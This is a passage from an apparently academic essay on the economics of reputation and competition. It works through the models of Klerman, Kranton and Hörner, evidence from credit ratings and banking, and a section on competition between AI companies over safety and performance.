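Klerman reaches a different conclusion because customers in his model notice only some of the bad work. A second product gives them more chances to catch the firm, so sharing a brand helps even in a competitive market. A laboratory that sells 100 water tests a year needs a price of $1.53. If it also sells 100 soil tests with the same cost and the same ρ, the yearly chance of detection rises from 9.5 to 18.1 percent, and the price it needs falls to $1.28 per test. The benefit disappears if customers who receive a bad soil test stop buying soil tests but still trust the water tests. Klerman thinks they are more likely to abandon both when the products share a trademark, as Toyota's cars do.

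For Rasmusen the extra incentive comes from monopoly profit, while for Klerman it comes from extra sales. Both incentives would apply to a company with a dominant search engine that launches a chatbot under the same name, and they may help explain Google's caution over chatbots in 2022. But if people would keep using the search engine after a chatbot scandal, its profits give the company little extra reason to keep its promises about the chatbot.

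### An AI company with more to lose than its challenger

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) study how much data a new AI company needs to match an established company's performance when the established company risks reputational damage that the newcomer largely escapes.

Each company in their model trains a system by linear regression, which fits a formula to examples. For every input, one answer is best for performance and another is best for safety. The company labels a share α of its examples with the performance answers and the rest with the safety answers, so a higher α improves performance but makes the system less safe. A company suffers reputational damage if its system's safety error exceeds a limit, which is stricter for the established company than for the newcomer. Each company gets the best performance it can within its limit, and all users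 choose the system that performs better.

With unlimited data, the system settles at a compromise between the two kinds of answer. If α is the weight on performance and L measures how far apart the two kinds of answer are, the performance error is (1 − α)²L and the safety error is α²L. Suppose L is 1 and the established company's safety error may not exceed 0.49. Its α can then be at most 0.7, which leaves a performance error of at least 0.09 however much data it has. A newcomer with no safety limit can set α to 1, and its performance error shrinks towards zero as it gathers data. It can enter the market once that error falls below 0.09, which takes a finite amount of data even if its rival has an unlimited amount.

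A stricter limit on the established company's safety error makes entry easier, because a looser one lets the company perform better. If the limit rose from 0.49 to 0.81, the company could set α to 0.9 and cut its performance error to 0.01. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research on language models that error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.34. At that rate, the newcomer would need roughly 640 times as much data as before to match the established company.

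When the established company's data are also limited, the amount the newcomer needs depends on how much its rival has. If the rival has little, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, which Jagadeesan and colleagues describe as fairly narrow, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly, so that if the established company gathers 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only about eight times as much. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement stops growing. A newcomer that also has a safety limit can still enter if its limit is looser, but the data it needs increase sharply as the two limits converge. Against a rival with unlimited data, halving the gap in achievable performance multiplies the requirement by about eight, and by 15 or more once the gap is small.

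Jagadeesan and colleagues assume the difference in safety limits, so their results show only what follows if reputation constrains large AI companies more than small ones. They justify this assumption by pointing out that rules issued or proposed in 2023 and 2024 placed heavier duties on companies that train with more computing power, and that the public is more likely to discover violations in a system that receives more queries. The second reason is close to Klerman's argument about detection, though the limit in their model is fixed regardless of a company's sales.

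The model also leaves out the central decision in the reputation literature, which is whether the profit from breaking a promise outweighs the loss of future customers. No company faces that decision because every company stays within its limit. Users choose on performance alone, so the reputational damage cannot come from customers who leave because they value safety. It works more like a penalty from regulators and the public.

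That difference explains why greater scrutiny has opposite effects on market structure in the two models. Klerman's customers want quality they can't see, so a firm that is easy to catch can win their trust at a lower price, and small rivals disappear. In the AI model, users get nothing from safety, so scrutiny only puts the large company at a disadvantage and helps small rivals enter. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this competition can reduce safety because newcomers use their freedom to commit more violations, which can lead to a race to the bottom. Which model fits AI better depends on how many customers would accept a higher price or worse performance in exchange for a safety promise they believed.

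Later research has not filled the gap. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that decide when to release a technology that may be unsafe. Liability for part of the harm discourages early release, and the prospect of a larger market share encourages it, but customers' trust plays no part. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, notes that Jagadeesan and colleagues examine barriers to entry rather than what makes established companies invest in safety. Tsoy takes up that question with a model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The businesses bear the losses from accidents, including damage to their reputations. The provider's own reputation does not suffer, but it can charge more for a safer system.

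Tsoy finds that total investment in safety stays the same or rises as the market grows. An additional competing business can reduce total investment when there are few competitors, because each business earns less, but can raise it when there are many, because the provider's spending benefits them all. The model covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice and excludes catastrophic risks.

A larger market encourages safety in Tsoy's model partly because safety training costs the same however many people use the system. The cancellation argument assumes instead that cheating saves a firm money on every unit. Suppose a laboratory's only cost is a yearly calibration of its instrument for $1,000, that its test results are worthless without the calibration, and that customers find out within a year if it skips the work. If the laboratory sells 1,000 tests a year at $1.04, it earns $40 a year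 by being honest. That income is worth $800, less than the $1,000 it saves by skipping the calibration, so it skips it. If it sells 10,000 tests a year at the same price, it earns $9,400 a year by being honest, which is worth $188,000, so it pays for the calibration.

Testing an AI model before release is a cost of this kind, although screening each conversation for misuse is not. So a larger company may have more to lose, relative to what it could save, by breaking a promise about testing. But this is true only while the price stays well above the larger company's lower cost per customer. If a rival of equal size forced the large laboratory to cut its price from $1.04 to 10.4 cents, the large laboratory too would earn only $40 a year from honesty, and it would skip the calibration.

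## How price competition can remove the premium

In Klein and Leffler's account, the premium survives because buyers refuse to deal with any firm that charges less than the quality-assuring price. Kranton finds that a trusted firm can sometimes lower its price for a while and still do better by keeping its promise, so sensible buyers would accept the lower price. Its rivals can do the same, and the premium that gave all of them a reason to keep their promises cannot last.

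### A market in which firms can win each other's customers

Kranton's game has two or more firms and many buyers, each of whom wants one unit per period. A high-quality unit costs c_H to make and a low-quality unit costs c_L. In each period, the firms announce their prices, and buyers then choose a firm and pay. Each firm decides which quality to make only after buyers have paid. By the end of the period, everyone knows which quality each firm supplied.

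A firm that has cheated makes no further profit. This punishment is the harshest possible in equilibrium, so if it cannot keep firms honest, no milder boycott can.

Earlier models assumed that firms don't compete for customers. In Kranton's model, a firm's market share depends on its own price, its rivals' prices, its previous share and luck. Luck matters because a firm is most tempted to cheat when it happens to have unusually many customers. It can then save c_H − c_L on each of them, while the profit it puts at risk depends on the smaller number it expects in an ordinary period.

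Kranton writes δ for today's value of a dollar received next period, so the usual 1/r becomes δ/(1 − δ). At a price of p, honesty pays even in a firm's busiest period if

**(p − c_H) × expected share × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (c_H − c_L) × highest share**

The lowest price that satisfies this condition is Kranton's quality-assuring price:

**p* = c_H + ((1 − δ)/δ) × (highest share/expected share) × (c_H − c_L)**

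Suppose two water-testing laboratories serve 1,000 households between them. As before, a full test costs $1, a crude one costs 60 cents and the interest rate is 5 percent. If each laboratory has 500 customers every year, the ratio of shares is 1 and the quality-assuring price is $1.02, as in the simpler model. Now suppose that each has only 300 regular customers and that the other 400 all go to the same laboratory each year, with chance determining which one. A laboratory then has 700 customers in a good year but averages 500. The ratio rises to 1.4, the premium to 2.8 cents and the price to $1.028.

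### Why buyers can trust a discount

In the steady market, each laboratory has 500 customers and charges $1.02. If one of them offered full tests at $1.01 for a single year, Klein and Leffler's buyers would conclude that it meant to cheat. Kranton's buyers would work out what the laboratory could gain by cheating and find that the discount makes no difference. At $1.02, the laboratory makes two cents on a full test and 42 cents on a crude one. At $1.01, it makes one cent and 41 cents, so cheating saves it 40 cents per test at either price.

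The laboratory's reason to be honest is the profit it expects in later years, when the price will be $1.02 again, so its incentive depends on how many customers it will have then. The table assumes that the discount attracts 200 households from the other laboratory and, as Kranton does, that a firm stays honest when honesty and dishonesty are equally profitable.

| Price this year | Customers this year | Customers in later years | Saving from cheating now | Future profit at stake | Can buyers trust it? |
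|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.02 | 500 | 500 | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| $1.01 | 700 | 700 | $280 | $280 | Yes |
| $1.01 | 700 | 500 | $280 | $200 | No |

If the new customers stay, the laboratory has more to gain from cheating but also more to lose, so its promise is as credible as before. The discount is also profitable. The laboratory earns $7 this year instead of $10, but its future profits are worth $280 instead of $200. Even 13 lasting customers would cover the cost of the discount.

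If the new customers leave when the discount ends, the laboratory earns more by cheating them before they go. Buyers foresee this and don't buy, so the laboratory gains nothing by offering the discount.

Kranton's result therefore holds only if a price cut brings a lasting increase in market share that is worth more than the profit the firm gives up during the sale. The cut must also not raise the ratio of the firm's highest possible share to the share it can expect later. In the market where this ratio was 1.4, a laboratory that might attract 840 customers during a sale would have to keep an average of 600 afterwards.

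When both conditions hold, high quality in every period cannot be an equilibrium. Firms cheat if the price is below the quality-assuring level, and each gains by undercutting the others if it is at or above that level. A promise of quality at a one-time discount is believable only because everyone expects the price to recover. If the laboratories keep undercutting each other, nobody can expect that recovery, so the future profit that made their promises believable is gone and buyers can rely only on the crude test.

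This argument applies to any number of firms above one. A market with two equal firms, and so an HHI of 5,000, can lose its premium if each firm can take the other's customers and keep them. Loyal customers lower the quality-assuring price and are worth winning because they stay, but they are also harder to lure away. The premium survives if a discount attracts nobody or only bargain hunters. It may also survive if growth is expensive, because a firm that needs new capacity must recover that cost. In the example, the discount adds $77 to the laboratory's value, so it would not be worthwhile if serving 200 more households required an $80 instrument.

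### Two reasons the price might hold

Buyers may still distrust a discount, as they do in Shapiro's model and can in Hörner's. Kranton replies that these buyers fear a cut in quality that the firm would not make. If they went to the cheaper laboratory and meant to stay, it would run the full test to keep them.

Her reply assumes that buyers know the firm's costs, what it will charge later and how many of its new customers will stay. A household that sees only that a water test is cheap can't tell whether the laboratory is building up its business or raising cash before it closes. It may be sensible to avoid both kinds of laboratory, and if most households did, the premium would survive.

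Firms may also keep prices up without a formal agreement. Kranton excludes this by assuming that firms do not respond to one another's past prices. If they do respond, a laboratory has little to gain from a discount that it expects to start a price war. Such restraint is generally easier with few firms. An undercutter can at most double its sales in a market shared equally by two laboratories, but could increase them twentyfold in one shared equally by twenty, so the temptation is far greater. Concentration can therefore protect the premium, but laboratories that can hold the price at $1.02 may also be able to hold it at $1.20.

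### Guilds and professional associations

Kranton suggests that industry associations may be needed to keep quality high. In her model, buyers already know which firms have cheated and boycott them, so setting standards and exposing members who break them would not be enough. An association must also limit entry, output or price cuts so that competition does not eliminate the premium.

Medieval guilds policed quality and limited competition among their members. German butchers' guilds banned members from pumping water into an animal's lungs and belly to make the meat heavier. In fourteenth-century Fez, guilds displayed defective goods on a pillory with the name of the worker who had made them. European guilds also required apprenticeships, limited the number of apprentices in each shop, banned work after nightfall and made members take long holidays. These rules limited how much each craftsman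 could sell, which made it harder for him to take business from others.

The American Medical Association is a more recent example. Until the 1870s, anyone could practise medicine in the United States. The association gradually gained control over licensing and medical school approval, and the number of doctors fell. Doctors' average real income more than doubled in the early twentieth century, and Kranton reports that the quality of medical practice improved dramatically.

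These cases fit Kranton's argument but do not test it, because the associations changed several things at once. Licensing exams exclude untrained doctors, which would raise average quality even if the remaining doctors earned no more than before. Guild inspections could have prevented fraud even without limits on output. Kranton's best historical evidence comes from English crafts in which members of rival guilds made the same goods. Guilds and customers both complained that this competition led to shoddy work, though the guilds had an obvious interest in saying so.

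The few statistical studies that Kranton cites also have mixed results. Kwoka found that advertising lowered both the price and the quality of optometrists' services, and Rose found that more profitable American airlines were safer, especially among small carriers. But Domberger and Sherr found that competition in routine legal work in Britain lowered prices and made clients more satisfied.

American courts have rejected the argument for protecting quality by restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that competitive bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The legal scholars Posner and Easterbrook defended the decision, arguing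 that customers will pay for quality if they have enough information, and that liability law and safety regulation can deal with cases where they don't. In Kranton's model, however, quality can collapse even though customers are willing to pay for it and fully informed about past cheating.

Kranton does not claim that restricting competition is harmless. In her model, every buyer purchases one unit, so a higher price only moves money from buyers to firms. In most real markets, a higher price would also lead some people to buy less or go without. Even the quality-assuring price has this effect because it exceeds the cost of production. A household that would pay $1.01 for a full water test doesn't get one at $1.02, although the test costs only $1 to run. An association with the power to keep the price at $1.02 could also raise it further, which would increase the loss to buyers.

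### Credit ratings after Fitch's expansion

Credit ratings provide a direct test of whether a new rival makes established firms less careful. A rating agency grades the risk that a company will fail to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business in the United States. Fitch, a smaller agency, expanded through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

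In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested whether the ratings issued by S&P and Moody's changed more in industries where Fitch gained more market share. Between the first and second halves of their 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and road transport and pipelines. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

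The established agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger. When that share was about 14 percentage points higher, ratings were higher by the equivalent of one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the difference shrank to about one company in nine.

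The ratings also became less informative, which matters because higher ratings alone would do little harm if every investor knew how to discount them. Bonds with better ratings normally pay lower interest, but Becker and Milbourn found that this link was about a third weaker where Fitch's market share was at the 75th percentile than where it was at the 25th.

S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated BBB− or better count as "investment grade", and those below as "speculative grade". Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch had 13 percent of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31 percent. The difference is large but rests on few cases, since only 40 of the 186 defaults in the sample were by investment-grade companies.

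Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. They also predicted its later share in each industry using only its 1995 share, which later events could not have influenced. This method gave a larger estimated effect on ratings, but the estimate varied so much between versions that they drew no firm conclusion about the effect's size.

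Companies could not easily have shopped around for the most generous agency, because S&P and Moody's rate almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations by reducing the future profit that a good reputation would bring.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and disagreed. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. For example, if Fitch gained share in industries that were becoming safer in ways that company accounts did not reveal, ratings there would have risen even if the agencies were as careful as before.

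In *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019) studied 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016 and found that S&P's ratings became stricter after its share of a region's market grew. An increase in share of one standard deviation was followed by a fall in ratings of about 0.6 of a step in the United States and 1.3 steps elsewhere.

They also studied a change in competition that was unrelated to the quality of ratings. In 2007, American regulators officially recognised a Japanese agency, and S&P and Moody's lost market share in Japan. Their ratings of Japanese companies then became more generous relative to their ratings of companies elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. This supports Becker and Milbourn's conclusion, but stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Hung and colleagues argue that agencies suffer only for ratings that prove too high,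 so a powerful agency may be overcautious. In the United States, default rates fell while ratings became stricter.

The effect of a new rival also depends on the market it enters. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. A second agency may therefore improve quality even if a third reduces it. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another rival, DBRS, did.

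Unlike most sellers, rating agencies are paid by the company issuing the bond, while investors use the rating for free. The issuer wants a high rating, but investors want an accurate one. A new agency gives the issuer another option if it dislikes an honest rating, so competition can lower quality by rewarding inflated ratings as well as by shrinking the premium. Becker and Milbourn found the largest increases in ratings among heavily indebted companies, which care most about their ratings. This is consistent with agencies trying harder to please the companies that pay them.

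*Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* (Lo 2012) combines the two effects in a model. In it, a rating agency makes most of its profit by rating sound companies. A second agency reduces that profit, and therefore the value of a good reputation, but does not reduce the gain from lying for an unsound company. Agencies therefore lie more often when there are two. In the condition for honesty, T falls while S stays the same.

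Competition may have the opposite effect where users pay for the information themselves. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and can soon check their short-term forecasts. A bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong, so a careless agency can go undetected for much longer. The credit-rating evidence therefore applies most closely to sellers whose customers do not want honesty, or whose mistakes take years to appear.

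### Bank charters and risk

Banks are another test of whether firms behave more cautiously when they have more future profit to lose. A bank's charter, its licence to operate, is valuable if regulation or a lack of rivals lets the bank earn extra profit. The owners lose that value if the bank fails.

Deposit insurance gives banks a reason to gamble because the insurer bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank's owners have invested $2 million in it, and a risky loan is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. The owners keep the $10 million if the loan goes well. If it goes badly, the bank fails, the owners lose their $2 million and the bank's charter, and the insurer pays the other $8 million. If the charter is worth $12 million, the owners would lose $14 million in a failure, so they refuse the loan. If competition reduces the charter's value to $5 million, they would lose only $7 million,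 so they make the loan.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this reasoning to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for almost fifty years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that increased competition had made bank charters less valuable, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital. In an earlier version, Keeley (1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that banks took more risk as their charters lost value.

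This evidence concerns the profit at stake, which corresponds to T, rather than reputation. Bank owners fear failure or closure by regulators, either of which would end their profit whatever customers believe. They do not fear losing depositors' trust, because insured depositors have little reason to leave a risky bank. Keeley's findings support the idea that valuable future business makes firms careful, but they cannot show whether customers would take that business away after a broken promise.

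Even for banks, the conclusion is disputed. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the empirical research and judged it "mixed". They also argued that concentration can make banks riskier, because banks with few rivals can charge more interest on loans, and borrowers who owe more are more likely to fail or to take bigger risks.

Suppose a company borrows $100 for a year and can choose between two projects. The safe one returns $115, while the risky one returns $122 half the time and otherwise nothing. If the project fails, the company repays nothing. If the bank charges 5 percent interest, the company keeps $10 from the safe project and an average of $8.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. If the bank charges 12 percent, the company keeps $3 from the safe project and an average of $5 from the risky one, so it chooses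 the risky one, and the bank loses its money half the time. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) extended the theory to banks that can also hold a safe asset, and again predicted that more competition would make bank failures less likely.

That prediction depends on how banks respond when lower interest rates make their borrowers safer. In *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking*, banks switch to riskier borrowers. Because competition has also reduced the value of their future business, they add more risk than the lower rates removed, so competition makes banks riskier overall, as Keeley found.

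Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism weakens the case for concentrated banking but has little bearing on promises in other industries. It works because a bank's price changes how its customers behave, which determines how safe the bank is, whereas raising the price of a laboratory's water test does not make the water more dangerous.

Later American evidence also complicates Keeley's account. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) describes research by Jayaratne and Strahan showing that loan losses fell after states began to let banks open branches more freely, apparently because better-run banks took business from worse-run ones. Competition can thus make an industry safer by changing which firms survive, even if it gives each firm less to protect.

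Furlong and Kwan then studied 1986 to 2003 and found that valuable charters clearly restrained banks' risk-taking early in the period but had less effect later, even though the average charter had become more valuable. They attribute the change to larger capital reserves and to regulation and lenders that made risky banks pay more for funds. A bank that already bears the cost of its risks has less need for a valuable charter to keep it careful.

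## Why a firm without rivals may stop trying: Hörner's model

Rivals could weaken the incentive for rating agencies and banks to be careful by shrinking the profit at stake. A monopolist keeps that profit but may have little reason to protect it, even if none of its customers are captive. Once customers are sure that a firm is good, they blame its failures on bad luck and keep paying as before. Hörner argues that rivals solve this problem, because customers who can switch freely will do so over even a slight doubt.

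### How a good name can stop rewarding effort

The problem first came up in a study of employees, *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), which asks whether concern for a future career is enough to make a manager work hard. A manager's output each year is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows exactly how talented the manager is, and employers see only the total. Employers pay in advance what they expect the manager to produce, so a good year raises later wages by making the manager look more talented.

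As the years pass, employers learn less from each new result because they already have a longer record. Suppose they start out as uncertain about the manager's talent as they are about a single year's luck. The first year's output then gets a weight of one half in their new estimate of talent, the ninth year's gets one tenth, and the ninety-ninth year's gets one hundredth. Extra work late in a career barely changes their estimate, so effort falls towards zero.

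Hörner applies this argument to a monopolist. Imagine a town with one coffee stall, which roasts a new batch of beans every month. A cup from a good batch is worth $1 to a customer, and a cup from a bad batch is worth nothing. Careful roasting costs an extra 10 cents a cup and produces a good batch 70 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for careless roasting. Some owners are inept and always roast carelessly, while good owners can choose. Customers taste the coffee but can't see the roasting, and they don't know which kind of owner they have.

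Suppose customers expect a good owner to take care every month. They would then pay 70 cents for a cup if they were certain the owner was good, and 35 cents if they were certain the owner was inept. If they were unsure, they would pay a price between the two that depended on their belief, which they revise after each batch.

| Belief that the owner is good | Price after a good batch | Price after a bad batch | Difference |
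|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.33 cents | 46.05 cents | 12.28 cents |
| 99% | 69.82 cents | 69.25 cents | 0.57 cents |
| 99.9% | 69.98 cents | 69.92 cents | 0.06 cents |

A good owner who always takes care will eventually convince almost everyone. Once customers are 99.9 percent sure the owner is good, a bad batch lowers the price by only 0.06 cents. Even if the price never recovered, the loss would equal about 6 cents today at an interest rate of 1 percent a month. Careful roasting raises the chance of a good batch by 35 percentage points, so it is worth about 2 cents a cup to the owner. It costs 10 cents, so the owner stops taking care.

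Customers can foresee this, so they can't reasonably expect a good owner to take care every month. High effort therefore can't last, even though a careful owner would have earned almost 60 cents a cup. A large profit margin doesn't encourage effort if a failure barely reduces it.

Holmstrom's manager has the same problem even though many employers compete to hire managers. Competition makes the manager's wage equal expected output, but one bad year hardly changes what employers expect. The manager eventually gains little from effort, because by then employers' opinion has almost stopped changing, and a small change in it changes the wage only slightly.

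Effort can survive if people never become certain of a manager's talent. Holmstrom shows that a manager keeps working if talent changes over time, because employers then have to keep looking at recent results. The incentive is stronger when talent changes more. Suppose a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today. If talent typically shifts each year by a tenth as much as luck moves output, an extra dollar of output earns the manager about 64 cents in higher future wages. If talent shifts by only a hundredth as much, the same dollar earns about 16 cents.

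Customers may stay uncertain about a firm because it could have changed hands. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) studies a market in which firms occasionally leave and newcomers, some of them inept, compete to take over the departing firms' reputations. Competent firms then choose high effort to distinguish themselves from inept ones. Competition is therefore not the only remedy for Holmstrom's problem, since a monopolist may also keep trying if customers have a lasting reason to doubt it.

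### How rivals make a small doubt costly

Hörner's model has so many firms and customers that no single one affects the market. He writes α for the chance that effort succeeds, β for the chance that a firm succeeds without effort, and c for the cost of effort per customer. For the coffee stalls, α is 0.7, β is 0.35 and c is $0.10. If φ (phi) is a customer's belief that a firm is good, then after a success it becomes

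**αφ / (αφ + β(1 − φ))**

With these figures, each good batch doubles the odds that the owner is good, and each bad batch cuts them by a little more than half.

At the end of each month, customers can stay or leave without penalty. They know what their own stall has served them but not what other stalls have served. In the basic version of the model, all open stalls charge the same price, no new ones open, and a stall that has lost all its customers closes.

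Suppose that half the owners are good and that a customer's stall has produced ten good batches in a row. She is 99.90 percent sure that its owner is good. The eleventh batch is bad, and her belief falls to 99.79 percent. If this were the only stall in town, the price she was willing to pay would hardly change. But stalls with eleven good batches are 99.95 percent likely to have good owners, and they charge the same price. Switching to one of them raises the expected value of her next cup by only about a twentieth of a cent, but she loses nothing by switching, so she leaves. The stall's other customers reason the same way, and it loses all its business.

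The customer doesn't need to see other stalls' records. If all of a stall's customers leave after one bad batch, any stall that still has customers must have produced only good batches.

Hörner proves that customers cannot be more patient than this if all firms charge the same price and good firms always make an effort. Since customers can switch for free, no group can stay worse off than another for long, so all must be equally confident in their firms. Customers of a firm that has never failed are the most confident, so they stay, and anyone less confident gains by leaving. Hörner compares this to Akerlof's market for lemons, because when the least satisfied customers leave, the remaining firms have to meet a higher standard.

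A good firm makes an effort if the cost is no greater than the future business it expects to save. Let V be the value next month of each customer the firm will then have, and let g be the number of customers it will have after a success for each one it has now. As before, δ is today's value of a dollar received next month. The condition is

**c ≤ (α − β) × δ × g × V**

This is the general condition for honesty, S ≤ q(T − D)/r, in another form. The saving from cheating is c, and α − β corresponds to the detection probability q, because it measures how much carelessness raises the chance of a failure. A distrusted firm earns nothing because it has no customers. If δ is 0.99, the business that a success preserves must be worth at least 29 cents for each current customer. Unlike the loss to a firm with rivals, the monopolist's loss from a failure shrinks towards zero as its reputation improves.

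The condition also includes a reward, because successful stalls take in the customers of failed ones, which makes g greater than 1. In the long run almost all the surviving owners are good, and 70 percent of them succeed in any month. Each successful stall then ends the month with about 1.43 times as many customers as it had before.

### The price that makes effort worthwhile

In that long run, a stall's risk of failing through bad luck exactly offsets its growth when it succeeds. On average, a careful stall can therefore expect to earn p − c per present customer every month, as if it faced no risk at all. Putting this into the condition gives the lowest premium that makes effort worthwhile:

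**p − c = rc / ((α − β)/α)**

At an interest rate of about 1 percent, the premium is 0.2 cents and the price is 10.2 cents.

Hörner's premium has the same form as the earlier ones. Klein and Leffler's was rc when customers always discovered cheating, and Klerman's was rc/s when they discovered it with probability s. Hörner's formula has (α − β)/α in place of s, which is the proportion by which carelessness reduces a stall's chance of surviving the month. Here the chance falls from 70 to 35 percent, so the proportion is one half. If careless roasting succeeded 63 percent of the time, the proportion would be only a tenth and the premium would rise to 1 cent. Customers would find it harder to tell care from luck, so they would have to pay more to make care worthwhile.

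The premium is small mainly because a successful stall wins its failed rivals' customers. In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner considers the case where disappointed customers leave the market instead. The price then has to be 18.9 cents, so the premium is more than forty times as large. Fear of losing customers is enough to sustain effort in this version, but only at a price fewer customers would accept.

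Competition removes the firms' overall profit but not the premium, because newcomers start by selling at a loss, as in Shapiro's model. A new stall charges minus 10 cents, meaning it gives away its coffee and pays each customer 10 cents to try it.

Stalls don't undercut one another, because the price is already the lowest at which taking care is profitable. Customers take a discount as a sign that the owner is about to become careless. Hörner concedes that sophisticated customers might still trust a stall that offers a discount, as Kranton's buyers do, so his model does not refute hers.

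### Established firms and newcomers

The basic model has an unrealistic feature. No stall ever opens after the start, so the survivors grow without limit. Hörner therefore builds a second version in which new firms enter every month and established firms charge more than newcomers. Customers are equally happy with either, because the better chance of a good outcome exactly makes up for the higher price. If φ₀ is the share of good firms among newcomers and φᵢ is the belief about a firm with i successes in a row, the price is

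**pᵢ = (α − β)(φᵢ − φ₀) − βc/(α − β)**

The first term is what customers will pay for the firm's better record. The second is a newcomer's loss on each customer.

Hörner illustrates this version with the same figures used here for the coffee stalls and assumes that only 5 percent of newcomers are good. The table shows a stall that keeps succeeding.

| Good batches in a row | Belief that the owner is good | Price of a cup | Customers for each one a new stall has |
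|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | −10.0 cents | 1 |
| 1 | 9.5% | −8.4 cents | 18 |
| 3 | 29.6% | −1.4 cents | 406 |
| 5 | 62.7% | 10.2 cents | 1,174 |
| 7 | 87.1% | 18.7 cents | 1,349 |
| 10 | 98.2% | 22.6 cents | 1,008 |

The price rises towards about 23 cents, but it doesn't cover the cost of careful roasting until the stall has produced five good batches in a row. A good owner has a 17 percent chance of getting that far, and an inept one about half a percent.

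Young stalls take care mainly because they hope to grow. A customer of a stall with one good batch is worth only 1.6 cents to the owner, so the first success has to bring 18 times as many customers to make care worthwhile. Later, each customer is worth more, so a stall needs less growth. The oldest stalls take care even though they are slowly losing customers, because each customer they keep is worth about 33 cents.

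This outcome is possible only if two conditions hold. Effort must not cost too much:

**c < δ(α − β)²(1 − φ₀)/α**

The right-hand side is about 16.5 cents, so a cost of 10 cents satisfies the condition. If effort cost more than that, successful stalls would have to grow so fast that the town would run out of customers.

Customers must also prefer the stalls to their best alternative. After paying for the cup, a customer gains 46.75 cents on average from any stall, new or old. The market works if the alternative is worth no more than that. For example, the only alternative might be careless coffee worth 35 cents.

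Established firms may stop making an effort if too many newcomers are reliable. If half of new stalls were good, the limit on the cost of effort would fall to 8.7 cents and the condition would fail. An established stall could no longer charge much more than a new one, so its record would not be worth protecting. To keep firms making an effort, customers must be able to go elsewhere, but they must also trust an established firm more than a newcomer.

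The result also holds when customers of the same stall can get different coffee. Hörner considers firms whose effort determines the share of their customers who have a good experience. Only the disappointed customers leave, so no firm loses all its business at once. But a careless firm loses more customers, so effort can still be profitable.

### Where the argument breaks down

Hörner notes that in the basic model, even a small switching cost eventually stops customers from leaving after a disappointing result. The customer who left after her eleventh cup gained about a twentieth of a cent by doing so, and she might have stayed if moving had taken any trouble. This gain keeps shrinking as customers become surer of the surviving stalls. Once it is smaller than the cost of switching, customers stay and the monopoly problem returns, even with many rivals in the market. Switching costs therefore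 matter as much as the number of sellers in any real market, including the one for AI models.

Hörner explains in the earlier version that the damage can spread. Once some disappointing firms keep their customers, a busy firm may no longer have a perfect record. Customers become less confident in the alternatives and so tolerate more failures from their own firm, which means that firms with excellent records can also disappoint customers and still keep them. The basic argument also fails if customers have only a rough idea of how good other firms are. For the argument to work, a customer who believes her stall is 99.79 percent likely to be good must be able to tell that its rivals are slightly better.

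Customers may also forgive a firm's poor performance if it lowers its price. Lawyers, doctors and professional athletes earn less after performing poorly, but they don't usually lose all their clients. Hörner finds that when customers forgive in this way, firms can keep making an effort only if effort costs them little and customers' alternatives are poor. Forgiveness weakens the incentive because a failing firm loses less and a successful one gains fewer customers from its rivals.

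In the earlier version, Hörner tests a very mild punishment. A stall that produces a bad batch keeps all its customers but misses a month's growth and has to repeat the same price instead of raising it. Effort can still be profitable, and the long-run price rises only from 10.2 to 10.7 cents. But the punishment works only while successful stalls can gain customers. If the number of customers per stall is fixed, the price eventually gets so close to its ceiling that repeating it costs almost nothing, and effort stops. Competition may therefore encourage effort less in a market where firms have little prospect of growing.

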